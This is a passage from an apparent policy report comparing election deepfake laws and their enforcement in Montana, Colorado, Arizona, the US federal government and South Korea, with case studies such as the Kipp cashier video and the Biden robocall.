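SB 25 still applied to every other campaign in Montana for the last 48 days before the election. If Bartel's committee had attacked a candidate with an unlabelled fake, that candidate would still have had to label a fake made in reply. Other committees could cite the ruling in their own lawsuits, but they had little time. The court took 61 days to decide Bartel's request for an injunction. At that pace, a committee that requested one on September 16 would have received a ruling on November 16, almost two weeks after the vote.

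In practice, officials may have hesitated to use a law that a judge had just found likely unconstitutional. No penalty under SB 25 seems to have become public by early December, and the state does not seem to have appealed. Candidates had less reason to hesitate because the order does not bind them, and one could still have sued Bartel in state court under SB 25.

Montana's legislature can next amend the law in its 2027 session. If it removed the words about injuring a reputation, it would answer the viewpoint objection, because the definition would depend only on intent to deceive a voter and would treat flattering and hostile fakes alike. The state would still have to defend the label requirement under strict scrutiny, or persuade a court that the easier test for election disclaimers applies.

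## Colorado and Arizona: narrower laws and their first complaints

Colorado and Arizona passed their election deepfake laws in May 2024, less than six months before the presidential election. Neither state bans a fake that carries a clear label, and both exempt satire and parody. No court seems to have blocked these laws, and hardly anyone used them before 2026.

### Colorado's disclosure law

Colorado enacted HB 24-1147 in less than four months. FastDemocracy's *Candidate Election Deepfake Disclosures* (2024) dates the bill's introduction to January 29 and Governor Jared Polis's signature to May 24. Secretary of State Jena Griswold had made the bill a priority, and her office handles complaints under it. The law applied from July 1, five weeks before the 90-day window for the general election opened.

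The law covers realistic images, audio and video made with generative AI that show a candidate or officeholder saying or doing something they never said or did. The slowed-down Pelosi clip of 2019 would fall outside it because the clip was not made with generative AI. According to Plural Policy's *Candidate Election Deepfake Disclosures* (2024), a person violates the law by distributing a fake it covers without the proper label while knowing that the fake is false or deceptive, or recklessly disregarding whether it is.

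The label must state that the item has been edited and that its content "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Montana used nearly the same sentence in its 2025 law and seems to have also borrowed some of Colorado's stated reasons, including the comparison with acting under duress.

Colorado requires the label's text to be about as large as any other text in the item, and the file's metadata must identify the AI tool (Wilson, 2026, *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’ Law*). Unlike California, which had a similar size rule, Colorado does not require the label on parodies.

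An outsider usually can't prove how somebody made a video. The Colorado Code of Regulations' *Complaints filed under section 1-45-111.7, C.R.S* (2024) lets the state presume that a suspected deepfake came from generative AI if the accused offers no substantial evidence of how they made it. The presumption is enough to take a case to a hearing officer, but it ends once the accused has answered the complaint there. The rule also accepts "substantial compliance" with the label requirements, so a small formatting mistake need not lead to a fine.

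The fine depends on what the sponsor spent on promotion, so someone who posts a video for free would probably pay little. Candidates can also sue for damages or a court order. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB24-1147* (2024) required candidates to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

### The cashier video

In June 2026, the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, posted a 45-second video attacking Proposition NN, a November ballot measure that would let the state keep tax revenue it otherwise had to refund. Supporters expected the measure to provide about $4.6 billion for schools over ten years. The video showed an AI-generated version of Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator who co-sponsored the measure, working as a grocery cashier. The fake Kipp refused to give a customer change because management had decided to keep it for education. A narrator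 then said Proposition NN would let the state keep people's tax refunds forever. For about three seconds, small text on the screen read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?"

Kipp had helped pass the deepfake law as a member of the state House in 2024, and Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024) lists her among the sponsors. She was running for reelection in 2026, so the law covered a fake of her even though the video was about a ballot measure. On August 5, the day the 90-day window opened, she complained to the secretary of state's office that the video lacked the required label. A spokesperson told Wilson that no one had previously filed a complaint within the period the law allows.

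By then the video was more than a month old, so the complaint, like Vikki Goodwin's in Texas, raised the question of whether leaving a video online during the window counts as distributing it. The state seems to have thought it does, because it opened an investigation on August 19, though the video was still up five days later.

In September, the office's Elections Division found that the Institute had "failed to include the clear and conspicuous disclaimer required by law". The case was still pending when CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) appeared around October 10. Voters approved Proposition NN on November 3. On November 25, Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported that the hearing officer, Macon Cowles, had dismissed the complaint and that Kipp could not refile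 it. Two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review.

Cowles agreed with the division that the label was deficient. But the law exempts satire and parody without defining either, so Cowles had to decide whether the video qualified. The division argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. David Lane, the Institute's lawyer, replied that no reasonable person would think the events in it were real.

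The division's argument was reasonable for parody, which usually imitates something its target has said or done, but weaker for satire. Turning a tax policy into a cashier who keeps the change is ordinary satirical exaggeration, and much political satire is also advocacy. If Colorado had fined the Institute, it would have punished a joke, which is what got California's AB 2839 into trouble. Even without a fine, the Institute had to defend its joke for about three months.

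### How long a complaint takes

Colorado's procedure begins with short deadlines. The division has ten days for an initial review, according to a hearing officer's order published by the Colorado Secretary of State. It can then move to dismiss the complaint, give the accused a chance to correct the violation, or take up to 30 more days to decide whether to send the case to a hearing officer. For Kipp's complaint, the 30 days ended on September 18, 46 days before the election, and the hearing took up the rest of the campaign.

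The complaint took 112 days, counting to the report of November 25, which was longer than the window. At that pace, Kipp would have had to file by July 14, three weeks before the window opened, to get a decision by election day. Coloradans also vote mostly by mail, so many had returned their ballots well before November 3.

An older Colorado case moved much more slowly. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* concerns a mailer for a state senate candidate that allegedly lacked a proper disclaimer. The division took that case to a hearing officer on July 20, 2023, and it was still undecided in June 2024. Montana's regulator took four months to announce that he would dismiss the first complaint about the pride-flag flyers, about as long as Colorado's took with Kipp.

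Kipp's fastest official remedy would have been a notice from the division giving the Institute a chance to correct the video. If the division had sent one on August 19 and the Institute had complied, the video would have carried a full label for the last 76 days of the campaign. But the Institute believed the law didn't apply to it and would probably have refused. Kipp could also have sued for an injunction, but judges rarely order people to stop speaking during a campaign, and the satire exemption would have been an obstacle there too.

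That left publicity, and by August 24 Kipp had issued a public statement about the video, and CBS Colorado and Colorado Newsline had covered the complaint. Anyone who saw that coverage learned more than two months before the vote that the cashier was fake.

An early ruling on the exemption would have helped both sides. A hearing officer needs only an afternoon to watch a 45-second video and hear argument about whether it is satire. The Institute could then have stopped paying a lawyer, and Kipp would have known by September that she had to respond to the video herself.

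### Arizona's two laws

Arizona has a fast procedure, but it leads to a much weaker remedy. The state passed two laws in 2024. FindLaw's *§ 16-1024. Deepfakes; candidates; exemptions; civil liability; definitions* reproduces SB 1359, a labelling law sponsored by Senator Frank Carroll. The Arizona Legislature's *16-1023. Digital impersonation of candidate or other person; relief; applicability; definitions* contains HB 2394, by Representative Alexander Kolodin, which lets people ask a judge to declare that a recording or image is fake.

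| | SB 1359 | HB 2394 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A realistic fake of a candidate on the ballot, meant to injure the candidate's reputation and to mislead | A convincing AI imitation of a candidate or any Arizona citizen, published without consent |
| Who is responsible | Whoever both made and distributed it | The publisher; for a paid ad, only those who originated, ordered, placed or paid for it |
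| Window | 90 days before an election | None, but the person shown must sue within two years |
| Exempt content | Satire and parody | Satire, parody, commentary, criticism and artistic expression |
| Usual consequence | A daily fine | A court declaration |

Both laws also exempt online platforms that host other people's material. SB 1359 does not specify the wording or type size of its label, which only has to make clear to a reasonable person that the item includes AI-generated content.

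Governor Katie Hobbs signed HB 2394, which had an emergency clause, on May 21, 2024. Orrick gives its effective date as June 4, five months before the general election. A candidate who wants a quick ruling files a complaint with a motion for a preliminary declaration, and the judge must decide within two days of receiving them, not counting weekends and court holidays. The candidate needs clear and convincing evidence that the item is a fake the law covers, and the election must be no more than 180 days away. People who are not facing an election can get the same quick ruling on other grounds, such as when the fake shows them committing a crime or would irreparably harm their reputation.

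The publisher has a right to argue against the motion. If nobody could serve the publisher in time, the judge can still rule, as long as the candidate has sworn to the complaint and explained why service failed. A preliminary ruling made in two days does not bind the court later in the case, so the court can still correct a mistake in it.

A candidate cannot use HB 2394 to have a fake taken down. Judges can order that, or award damages, only for certain sexual fakes of people who were not public figures. Axios' *How Arizona is trying to fight election deepfakes* (2024) attributes this limit to the belief that nobody can get a fake off the internet anyway. But a campaign that won a declaration could tell voters that a court had looked at the evidence and agreed that the recording was not real.

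The Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1359* summarises an earlier version of the bill that made an unlabelled deepfake a class 1 misdemeanor. The House later replaced the crime with a civil penalty, which is now $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that, so leaving an unlabelled fake up for the entire 90-day window costs $2,025.

### A congressional primary and a false endorsement

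Joseph Chaplik, a former state representative, sued for defamation and cited both laws on July 9, 2026, twelve days before the Republican primary for a seat in Congress. Phoenix New Times' *Joseph Chaplik sues for defamation over dark-money PAC’s attack ads* describes signs by a Virginia group, Conservatives for Effective Government, that called him a "job killer". The signs showed an AI-generated image of Chaplik in a "Worker Power" T-shirt with a black fist on it, and carried no AI label. Neither the newspaper nor Gregg Leslie, who runs Arizona State University's First Amendment Clinic, could find an earlier case that cited either law.

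Less than a week before the primary, the court had not scheduled a hearing. The two-day deadline applies only to a motion for a preliminary declaration. Chaplik instead wanted damages and an order to stop the ads, neither of which HB 2394 offers a public figure. If he had asked for a declaration and the judge had received the papers on the day he sued, a ruling would have been due on July 13, eight days before the vote.

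He might not have won, because HB 2394 excludes "criticism", and a sign that attacks a candidate's record is criticism in the ordinary sense. On that reading, the law would not cover most attack ads, however convincing the fake. A court could instead read the exclusion as protecting only fakes that comment openly on their subject, but no judge seems to have ruled on this. No result in Chaplik's case seems to have become public by early December.

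The other Arizona dispute came from the East Valley, the suburbs east of Phoenix. In September 2026, images on social media linked Lorena Austin, a Democratic state representative, to a campaign called "Demócratas por Biggs". Andy Biggs was the Republican candidate for governor. Rummel and Barchenger (2026), in *Arizona Democratic lawmaker*, reported on September 11 that Austin said the images were fake. Yard signs reading "Democrats for Biggs" also appeared in Phoenix, Mesa and Chandler. Swarner (2026), in *There's a problem with these 'Democrats for Biggs' signs*, reported at the end of the month that Democrats were not behind the signs and that Austin had never posed for the AI-generated photo.

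HB 2394 seems made for this kind of case. The question was simple, Austin could answer it under oath, and a judge would have had to rule within two court days. SB 1359 fits less well because it requires an intent to injure the reputation of the candidate shown, and whoever invented the endorsement could argue that they wanted to help Biggs, not hurt Austin. No court declaration or fine seems to have followed by early December, so the public correction came from Austin and the press.

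### Is Arizona's design the safer model?

National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026), written by campaign lawyers, recommends that other states follow Arizona's approach. It argues that SB 1359 is narrow because it covers only fakes that are both deceptive and fraudulent, and only for 90 days. HB 2394 lets only the person shown sue and mainly offers declarations, so the threat of a large award doesn't deter people from speaking. The article contrasts both laws with California's AB 2839. Campaign lawyers often advise the committees that have to follow such rules, and those committees have a reason to prefer light ones.

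No court seems to have decided whether the laws are constitutional, though the article treats the question as settled. The article also appeared in July 2026, two months before the Montana ruling on viewpoint discrimination. SB 1359 is more open to a viewpoint discrimination challenge than Montana's law was, because it covers only fakes meant to injure a candidate's reputation. HB 2394 is much easier to defend because it treats fakes that favor a candidate the same as fakes that attack one, and because a publisher who loses in court to a candidate pays no fine and can leave the item online.

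Critics reply that laws this mild change very little. In October 2025, a six-second deepfake on X showed Governor Hobbs promising that people would not recognise Arizona by the end of another term. A Republican state senator reposted it, and it drew more than 10,000 views. *Few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes* (Arizona Capitol Times, 2025) reports that the video broke neither law. It fell outside SB 1359's window because the election was more than a year away. HB 2394 has no window, so Hobbs could arguably have asked for a declaration, but to get one quickly she would have had to show something like irreparable harm to her reputation.

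Priya Sundareshan, the Democratic leader in the state Senate, doubted that the two laws would deter anyone. The sums involved support her view. Conservatives for Effective Government raised $350,000 in the three months before the last weeks of the primary campaign, and four weeks of unlabelled signs would cost it $475 under SB 1359.

Kolodin defended what he called "the light touch" and pointed out that nobody had needed his law in 2024. The state's election security chief, Michael Moore, had seen only a few crude deepfakes that year, so the lack of cases may reflect a lack of convincing fakes. That explanation is less convincing for the lack of declarations in 2026, when both Chaplik and Austin had material they could have taken to a judge.

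Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute prefers that campaigns answer fakes themselves, because a reply on social media is faster than any court. Austin's denial appeared in the press by September 11, without a lawsuit. A judge's declaration might still persuade voters who would not believe a Democrat about a Republican campaign. If it had taken two court days, it would have come more than seven weeks before the election.

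## The United States federal government: an old telephone law and no new statute

By December 2026, Congress had passed no law on election deepfakes. After a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay home in January 2024, federal officials had to rely on statutes written for telephone calls.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in a voice that sounded like Biden's. The call included "malarkey", a favourite word of his, and told them to "save your vote for the November election". Biden had not recorded it. He was not on the primary ballot, and his supporters were running a write-in campaign.

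The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast companies, reconstructed the scheme from emails, text messages and an interview. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and emailed it on Saturday at 8:57 a.m. to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

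Kramer also chose the caller ID number. He wanted a local one because people would be more likely to answer, and he found it in the campaign-finance filings of the group behind the write-in effort. Fortune (2024) reported that it belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Voice Broadcasting made 9,581 calls in about an hour. With Kramer's permission, it had added a sentence telling people to call the same number if they wanted no more calls, so Sullivan kept getting calls through dinner.

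Sullivan spent that night and all of Monday trying to correct the message, and reported it to the state attorney general on Monday morning. News outlets covered the calls that day, and the White House confirmed that the recording was fake. Voters could therefore hear the correction before the polls opened on Tuesday.

Investigators took longer to find the culprit. They traced the calls from Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle many of them, back through two companies to Kramer. He publicly admitted his role only three days after the magician told NBC News about the job on February 23. Kramer said he had wanted to show that AI needed rules. He was also doing ballot-access work for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but said the Phillips campaign had known nothing about the calls.

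### What the FCC's ruling covers

On February 6, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating unlawful robocalls. If Lingo did not comply within 48 hours, other phone companies could refuse all its traffic. On February 8, 18 days after the calls, the commission ruled unanimously that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 applies to AI-generated voices. The commission's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, had announced the proposal about a week earlier, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024).

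The 1991 Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the commission decided that a cloned voice is artificial. The commission could move quickly because it was interpreting an existing law. The FCC (2024) said the ruling, which took effect the same day, would give state attorneys general new tools against voice-cloning scams.

The same press release overstated the ruling by saying it made AI voices in robocalls "illegal". *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that callers may still use AI voices if they follow the rules for other artificial or recorded messages. The main rule is that the person called must have agreed beforehand, though Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) notes exceptions. Under one exception, FCC rules let campaigns make up to three recorded calls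 to a landline in 30 days without consent.

The ruling probably made little difference to the legal status of Kramer's calls. They played a recording, so the word "prerecorded" already covered them. It matters more for software that generates speech during a call and can hold a conversation with a voter.

The Act also regulates how someone makes a call, and has no general test of whether the message is true. An AI-voiced call to a mobile phone is unlawful if the recipient never agreed to it, even if the message is honest, and a dishonest call may comply if the recipient did agree. Squire Patton Boggs (2024), another law firm, adds that the ruling does not require consent to use AI for text. The ruling also does not apply to television ads, mailers or social media posts, so it would not have covered the Harris video, Dan Patrick's football ad in Texas or the cashier video in Colorado.

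This limit makes the Act easier to defend in court because no official has to decide whether a message is deceptive or likely to hurt a candidate. Those judgments caused serious legal trouble for California and Hawaii. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), campaign consultants challenged the Act's ban on robocalls to mobile phones. The Supreme Court struck out an exception for collectors of government debt but left the ban in place.

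### The penalties, and who paid

| Case | Legal basis | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Lingo | Caller-ID authentication rules | Settlement, August 21, 2024 | $1 million |
| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 | Fine, September 26, 2024 | $6 million, which Kramer refused to pay |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | State laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal, June 13, 2025 | None |
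| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer | Federal voting-rights and telephone law, state election law | Default judgment, November 21, 2025 | $22,500, which Kramer refused to pay |

The FCC imposed the largest penalty under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm, whether or not the call uses AI. The commission verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the FCC could not have imposed this fine.

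The FCC first proposed fining Lingo $2 million for failing to vouch properly for the calls it passed on, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024). Lingo said it had no part in producing the calls. It paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully. Those checks may do more than Kramer's fine to prevent another such robocall, because they happen before the calls go out.

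New Hampshire had no election deepfake law in January 2024, so its prosecutors also used older statutes. They argued that the message suggested people who voted in the primary could not vote in November, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). The defence called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. Kramer admitted creating the calls, but the jury acquitted him on every charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

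The FCC had interpreted the message as the prosecutors did, but Kramer never contested the agency's findings. The message can also be read more mildly, as a campaign's tactical advice to supporters to "save" their votes. Kramer contested the charges at trial, and the state failed to prove them beyond a reasonable doubt.

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting-rights group, and three voters who had received the calls brought a private lawsuit in March 2024 against Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and its affiliate Life Corporation. The magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) lists claims under the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 telephone law and New Hampshire's election statutes. The three companies settled. Kramer never appeared, so the court ruled against him on all four counts and permanently barred him from similar schemes, according to *League of Women Voters of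 New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a case page by Free Speech For People, which helped represent the plaintiffs.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer would not pay the three voters and had also refused to pay the FCC. He called the lawsuit a publicity stunt and pointed to his acquittal, but an acquittal does not cancel a civil judgment or a federal fine. If someone does not pay such a fine within 30 days, the Justice Department handles collection, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. Neither a payment by Kramer nor a collection suit seems to have become public by early December 2026, so Lingo's $1 million is probably the only penalty the federal government has received.

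### The election commission's narrow answer

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, was already considering deepfakes before the robocall. In July 2023, Public Citizen petitioned it to clarify that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deceptive AI material. The FEC received more than 2,000 public comments. On September 19, 2024, 47 days before the presidential election, it voted not to begin writing a new regulation, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

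The FEC instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads an existing law. In it, the FEC states that the ban applies whatever technology someone uses. Commissioners adopted the rule five to one, but it lacks the force of law, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* by the AAPC, the political consultants' trade association.

Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard welcomed the clarity "at a critical time leading up to the 2024 election" in their *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had attacked the draft in the group's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, saying the agency was about to "punt on a simple request".

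The rule settled that using AI is no defence, which few people had disputed, but left open which deepfakes the ban covers. The relevant clause applies to federal candidates and their agents who fraudulently present themselves as speaking for an opponent on a matter that damages the opponent, so it does not cover an independent video maker like Christopher Kohls.

Even a deepfake posted by a candidate may not qualify. In August 2026, Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, posted an AI-generated video in which his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, says she wants to exploit "as much corruption as possible". Cooke's lawyers demanded in a letter that he stop, Walker reports, and he replied with an AI-generated duck shouting "cease and desist". Van Orden had posted the video from his own account and did not claim to speak for Cooke's campaign. Public Citizen would argue that putting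 words in a candidate's mouth misrepresents who is speaking, but the FEC left such questions to be decided case by case.

The FEC seems to have adopted no further rule on AI by December 2026. For months beginning in May 2025, it had fewer than the four commissioners it needs to adopt one.

### The advertising rule and the Senate bills

In July 2024, the FCC proposed a rule requiring broadcasters, cable operators and satellite providers to ask whether political ads contained AI-generated material and to announce it on air if they did. The proposal did not cover online ads. Perkins Coie, a law firm that advises campaigns, still described it as pending after the Kramer fine that September. Brendan Carr, one of two commissioners who had voted against it, became the FCC's chair in January 2025. The commission does not seem to have adopted the rule since.

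Congress had a more direct route. In May 2024, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills championed by Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat:

- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated media of federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and news coverage.
- The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have required labels on political ads that AI had substantially generated or altered.
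- The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would have produced guidance for election officials.

None of the three bills got a vote of the full Senate. Klobuchar tried that summer to pass the ban and the labelling bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and a Republican objected. All three died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in 2025, but Congress had still set no standard when Walker wrote in October 2026. Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* also describes campaigns working without federal rules on AI in elections.

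The 2024 election therefore hurried the agencies more than Congress. The FEC could act before the election by issuing an interpretation, but a bill needed floor time and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. As a result, some voters have no specific protection. Louisiana's 2026 law, for example, omits candidates for Congress, and no federal law fills that gap.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

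Since 2025, the main federal effort on state AI laws has been to limit them. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were trying again to block enforcement. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11.

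The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It directs the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. It gives the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also tells the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers.

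The administration set a deadline of March 11, 2026 for the Commerce list and the FTC statement, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported in April that neither had appeared. The FTC published a proposed statement on July 1. A president can let such a deadline pass without much consequence, so it puts less pressure on the government to act than an election does.

That proposal singled out Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, which is separate from the state's deepfake law. The Justice Department and xAI had sued over the discrimination law. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The threat of a lawsuit may have helped to change the law, although the state had other reasons to revise it.

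### Are election deepfake laws within reach?

The executive order does not mention elections or deepfakes, but its wording is broad enough to cover state laws on them. The task force may sue on the ground that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations, or is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The order's list of protected subjects includes child safety and states' own use of AI, but not elections. The list limits only what the White House may ask Congress to override, so it would not stop the task force from suing.

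Disclosure laws look the most vulnerable to the order, which tells Commerce to identify laws that may force AI "developers or deployers" to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A campaign that publishes an AI-made ad is arguably a deployer. Judges have ruled against label requirements in California, Hawaii and Montana. Texas and Minnesota could argue that their bans are not AI laws because they do not mention AI.

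The FTC's theory fits deepfake laws poorly because it concerns state laws that require changes to truthful outputs, while deepfake laws target false ones. The FTC's power also covers commerce rather than campaign speech. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California's AB 2839 in court, argues that the FTC cannot override state law in any case. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute either, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override one.

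The Justice Department does not seem to have challenged any election deepfake law by early December 2026. Private plaintiffs brought the California, Hawaii and Montana cases. But in August 2026, the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). With little effort, the department could file a similar statement in X's case against Minnesota's election ban without suing the state itself.

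The leading bill in Congress poses less of a threat to state election deepfake laws. Kelley (2026) described a bipartisan House draft in June in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The later FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would block states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would preserve state rules for people who use AI, which should include most election deepfake laws because they regulate whoever makes or spreads a fake. In November 2026, Trahan proposed letting states keep any rule stricter than the federal one. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's AI agenda is still unclear.

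## South Korea: a 90-day ban and thousands of removals

While bills on election deepfakes stalled in the US Congress, South Korea's National Assembly passed a nationwide ban in December 2023, less than four months before a general election. The ban covers more speech than any of the American laws. The National Election Commission, which runs the country's elections and polices campaigning, has since found almost 20,000 posts it considers illegal under the new rules. It has asked websites to delete nearly all of them, and few of the people responsible have been charged.

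### What Article 82-8 prohibits

The rules are in Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act. Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), a statement by a digital-rights group that opposes the law, gives the main paragraph in English. From 90 days before an election until election day, nobody may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-generated sounds, images or videos that are "difficult to distinguish from reality" for the purpose of campaigning. 김's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해* quotes the Korean text, which refers to AI technology "and the like", so the ban may also reach fakes made with other software.

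Before the last 90 days, a label is enough. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* sets out both sets of penalties:

| | Last 90 days | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI campaign material | Illegal, with or without a label | Lawful if a label tells viewers that it is virtual |
| Penalty | Up to seven years in prison, or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won | A fine of up to 10 million won, with heavier penalties if an unlabelled item also spreads false information |

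Ten million won is about $6,800, so the lowest fine under the ban is higher than the $5,000 maximum in Maryland.

The 90-day ban does not depend on whether the material is false or deceptive, whether it harms anyone, or whether the person shown agreed to it. A candidate who posts an AI video of herself reading her own manifesto would break the law if the video looked real, even if it carried a label. Under California's AB 2839, the label would have made that video lawful, and Minnesota's ban would not apply because she consented. The main limit on the Korean ban is that it covers only material intended for campaigning. By 2026, a deepfake showed President Lee Jae Myung urging people to invest in an AI platform. Article 82-8 would not cover it unless its makers also wanted to win or lose him votes.

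Much therefore depends on the words "difficult to distinguish from reality". On April 11, 2025, the commission explained this phrase to the companies that run South Korea's main portals and online communities. The commission said voters should be able to tell intuitively, with common sense, that the material is not real, and that "even a slight possibility of misunderstanding" makes it illegal, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. This test is stricter than the reasonable-person test in most US statutes because it also protects unusually credulous viewers. The cashier video in Colorado, which a hearing officer treated as satire, might well have failed it.

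### From the Yoon avatars to a ban

In early 2022, South Korean parties treated AI likenesses as a clever way to campaign. Lee Jun-seok, then leader of the conservative People Power Party, introduced "AI Yoon Suk Yeol", an avatar of the party's presidential candidate that gave cheeky answers to submitted questions. The series was popular with voters in their twenties and thirties, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). The avatar also gave a congratulatory speech at a hotel in Jeonju.

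Yoon won, and in the local elections that June, some of the party's candidates used the avatar in fake videos in which Yoon, by then president, appeared to endorse them. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the commission could do little about these videos because the election law had no penalties for them. Open Net Korea sees less of a gap in the law, because the commission had said before the ban existed that a deepfake presenting false facts could fall under the existing crime of publishing false information. An endorsement that a president never gave looks like a false fact, so that crime might already have covered the videos that prompted the demand for a new offence.

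The Assembly's special committee on political reform took up the subject in November 2023, 17 months after the fake endorsements and five months before the general election. Members first leaned towards broadly allowing AI material if it was clearly labelled, and they discussed how AI could make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who now leads the People Power Party, objected that it was "difficult to legally define the scope of fake videos" and that the potential for abuse was extensive. His objection helped turn the committee towards a blanket ban for the last 90 days before an election.

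Jang's point is an odd basis for a criminal offence, since prosecutors still have to know which videos the offence covers. But the ban is simpler to apply, because officials only have to decide whether a video looks real, whether AI made it and whether someone posted it to campaign, not whether it is deceptive. That helps a body that reviews thousands of posts, but it puts harmless material under the same ban as lies. Judges in California and Hawaii counted unclear wording against the state, whereas in South Korea the difficulty of drafting clear wording became a reason to prohibit more.

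Legislators seem to have based the length of the window on little evidence about deepfakes. They looked at California's 60-day rule of 2019, but the 90 days they chose matched a Korean rule that stops Assembly members from publishing reports on their legislative work before a general election. Unlike California's rule, the Korean ban made no exception for labelled fakes.

### A window that opened before the law took effect

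The Assembly passed the ban on December 20, 2023, 112 days before the general election of April 10, 2024. News coverage that day said the ban would start on January 11, 90 days before the vote. It also said the amendment would take effect one month after promulgation, the formal publication of a new law, which would be too late for a January 11 start. A Supreme Court judgment, *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), dates the amending act to December 28, so the one-month wait ended in late January, about two and a half weeks after the 90-day window opened.

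In the meantime, a campaign could publish a realistic deepfake without breaking Article 82-8, although the older offence of spreading false information still applied. The law took effect one month after promulgation, so the government would have had to promulgate it by about December 11 to cover the full 90 days. The gap was much smaller than California's in 2024, and the ban still covered the last ten weeks of the campaign.

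The 2025 presidential election exposed a different problem with counting the 90 days back from a vote. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025, after he declared martial law, and the government set a new election for June 3. Ninety days before that was March 5, a month before anyone could have known the election date. A prosecutor would have a hard time punishing someone for a post made in mid-March, before there was a campaign. The commission put special response teams to work on April 9, 55 days before the vote.

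### Almost 20,000 posts

Officials detected 388 illegal AI items online during the 2024 general election and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential election, according to Interior Ministry figures in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026). By May 20, 2026, the commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 deepfake posts connected with the June 3 local elections. That number was growing by hundreds a day and needed to grow by only about 120 a day to pass the 2025 total by the vote, so it almost certainly did. The commission does not seem to have published a final count by early December.

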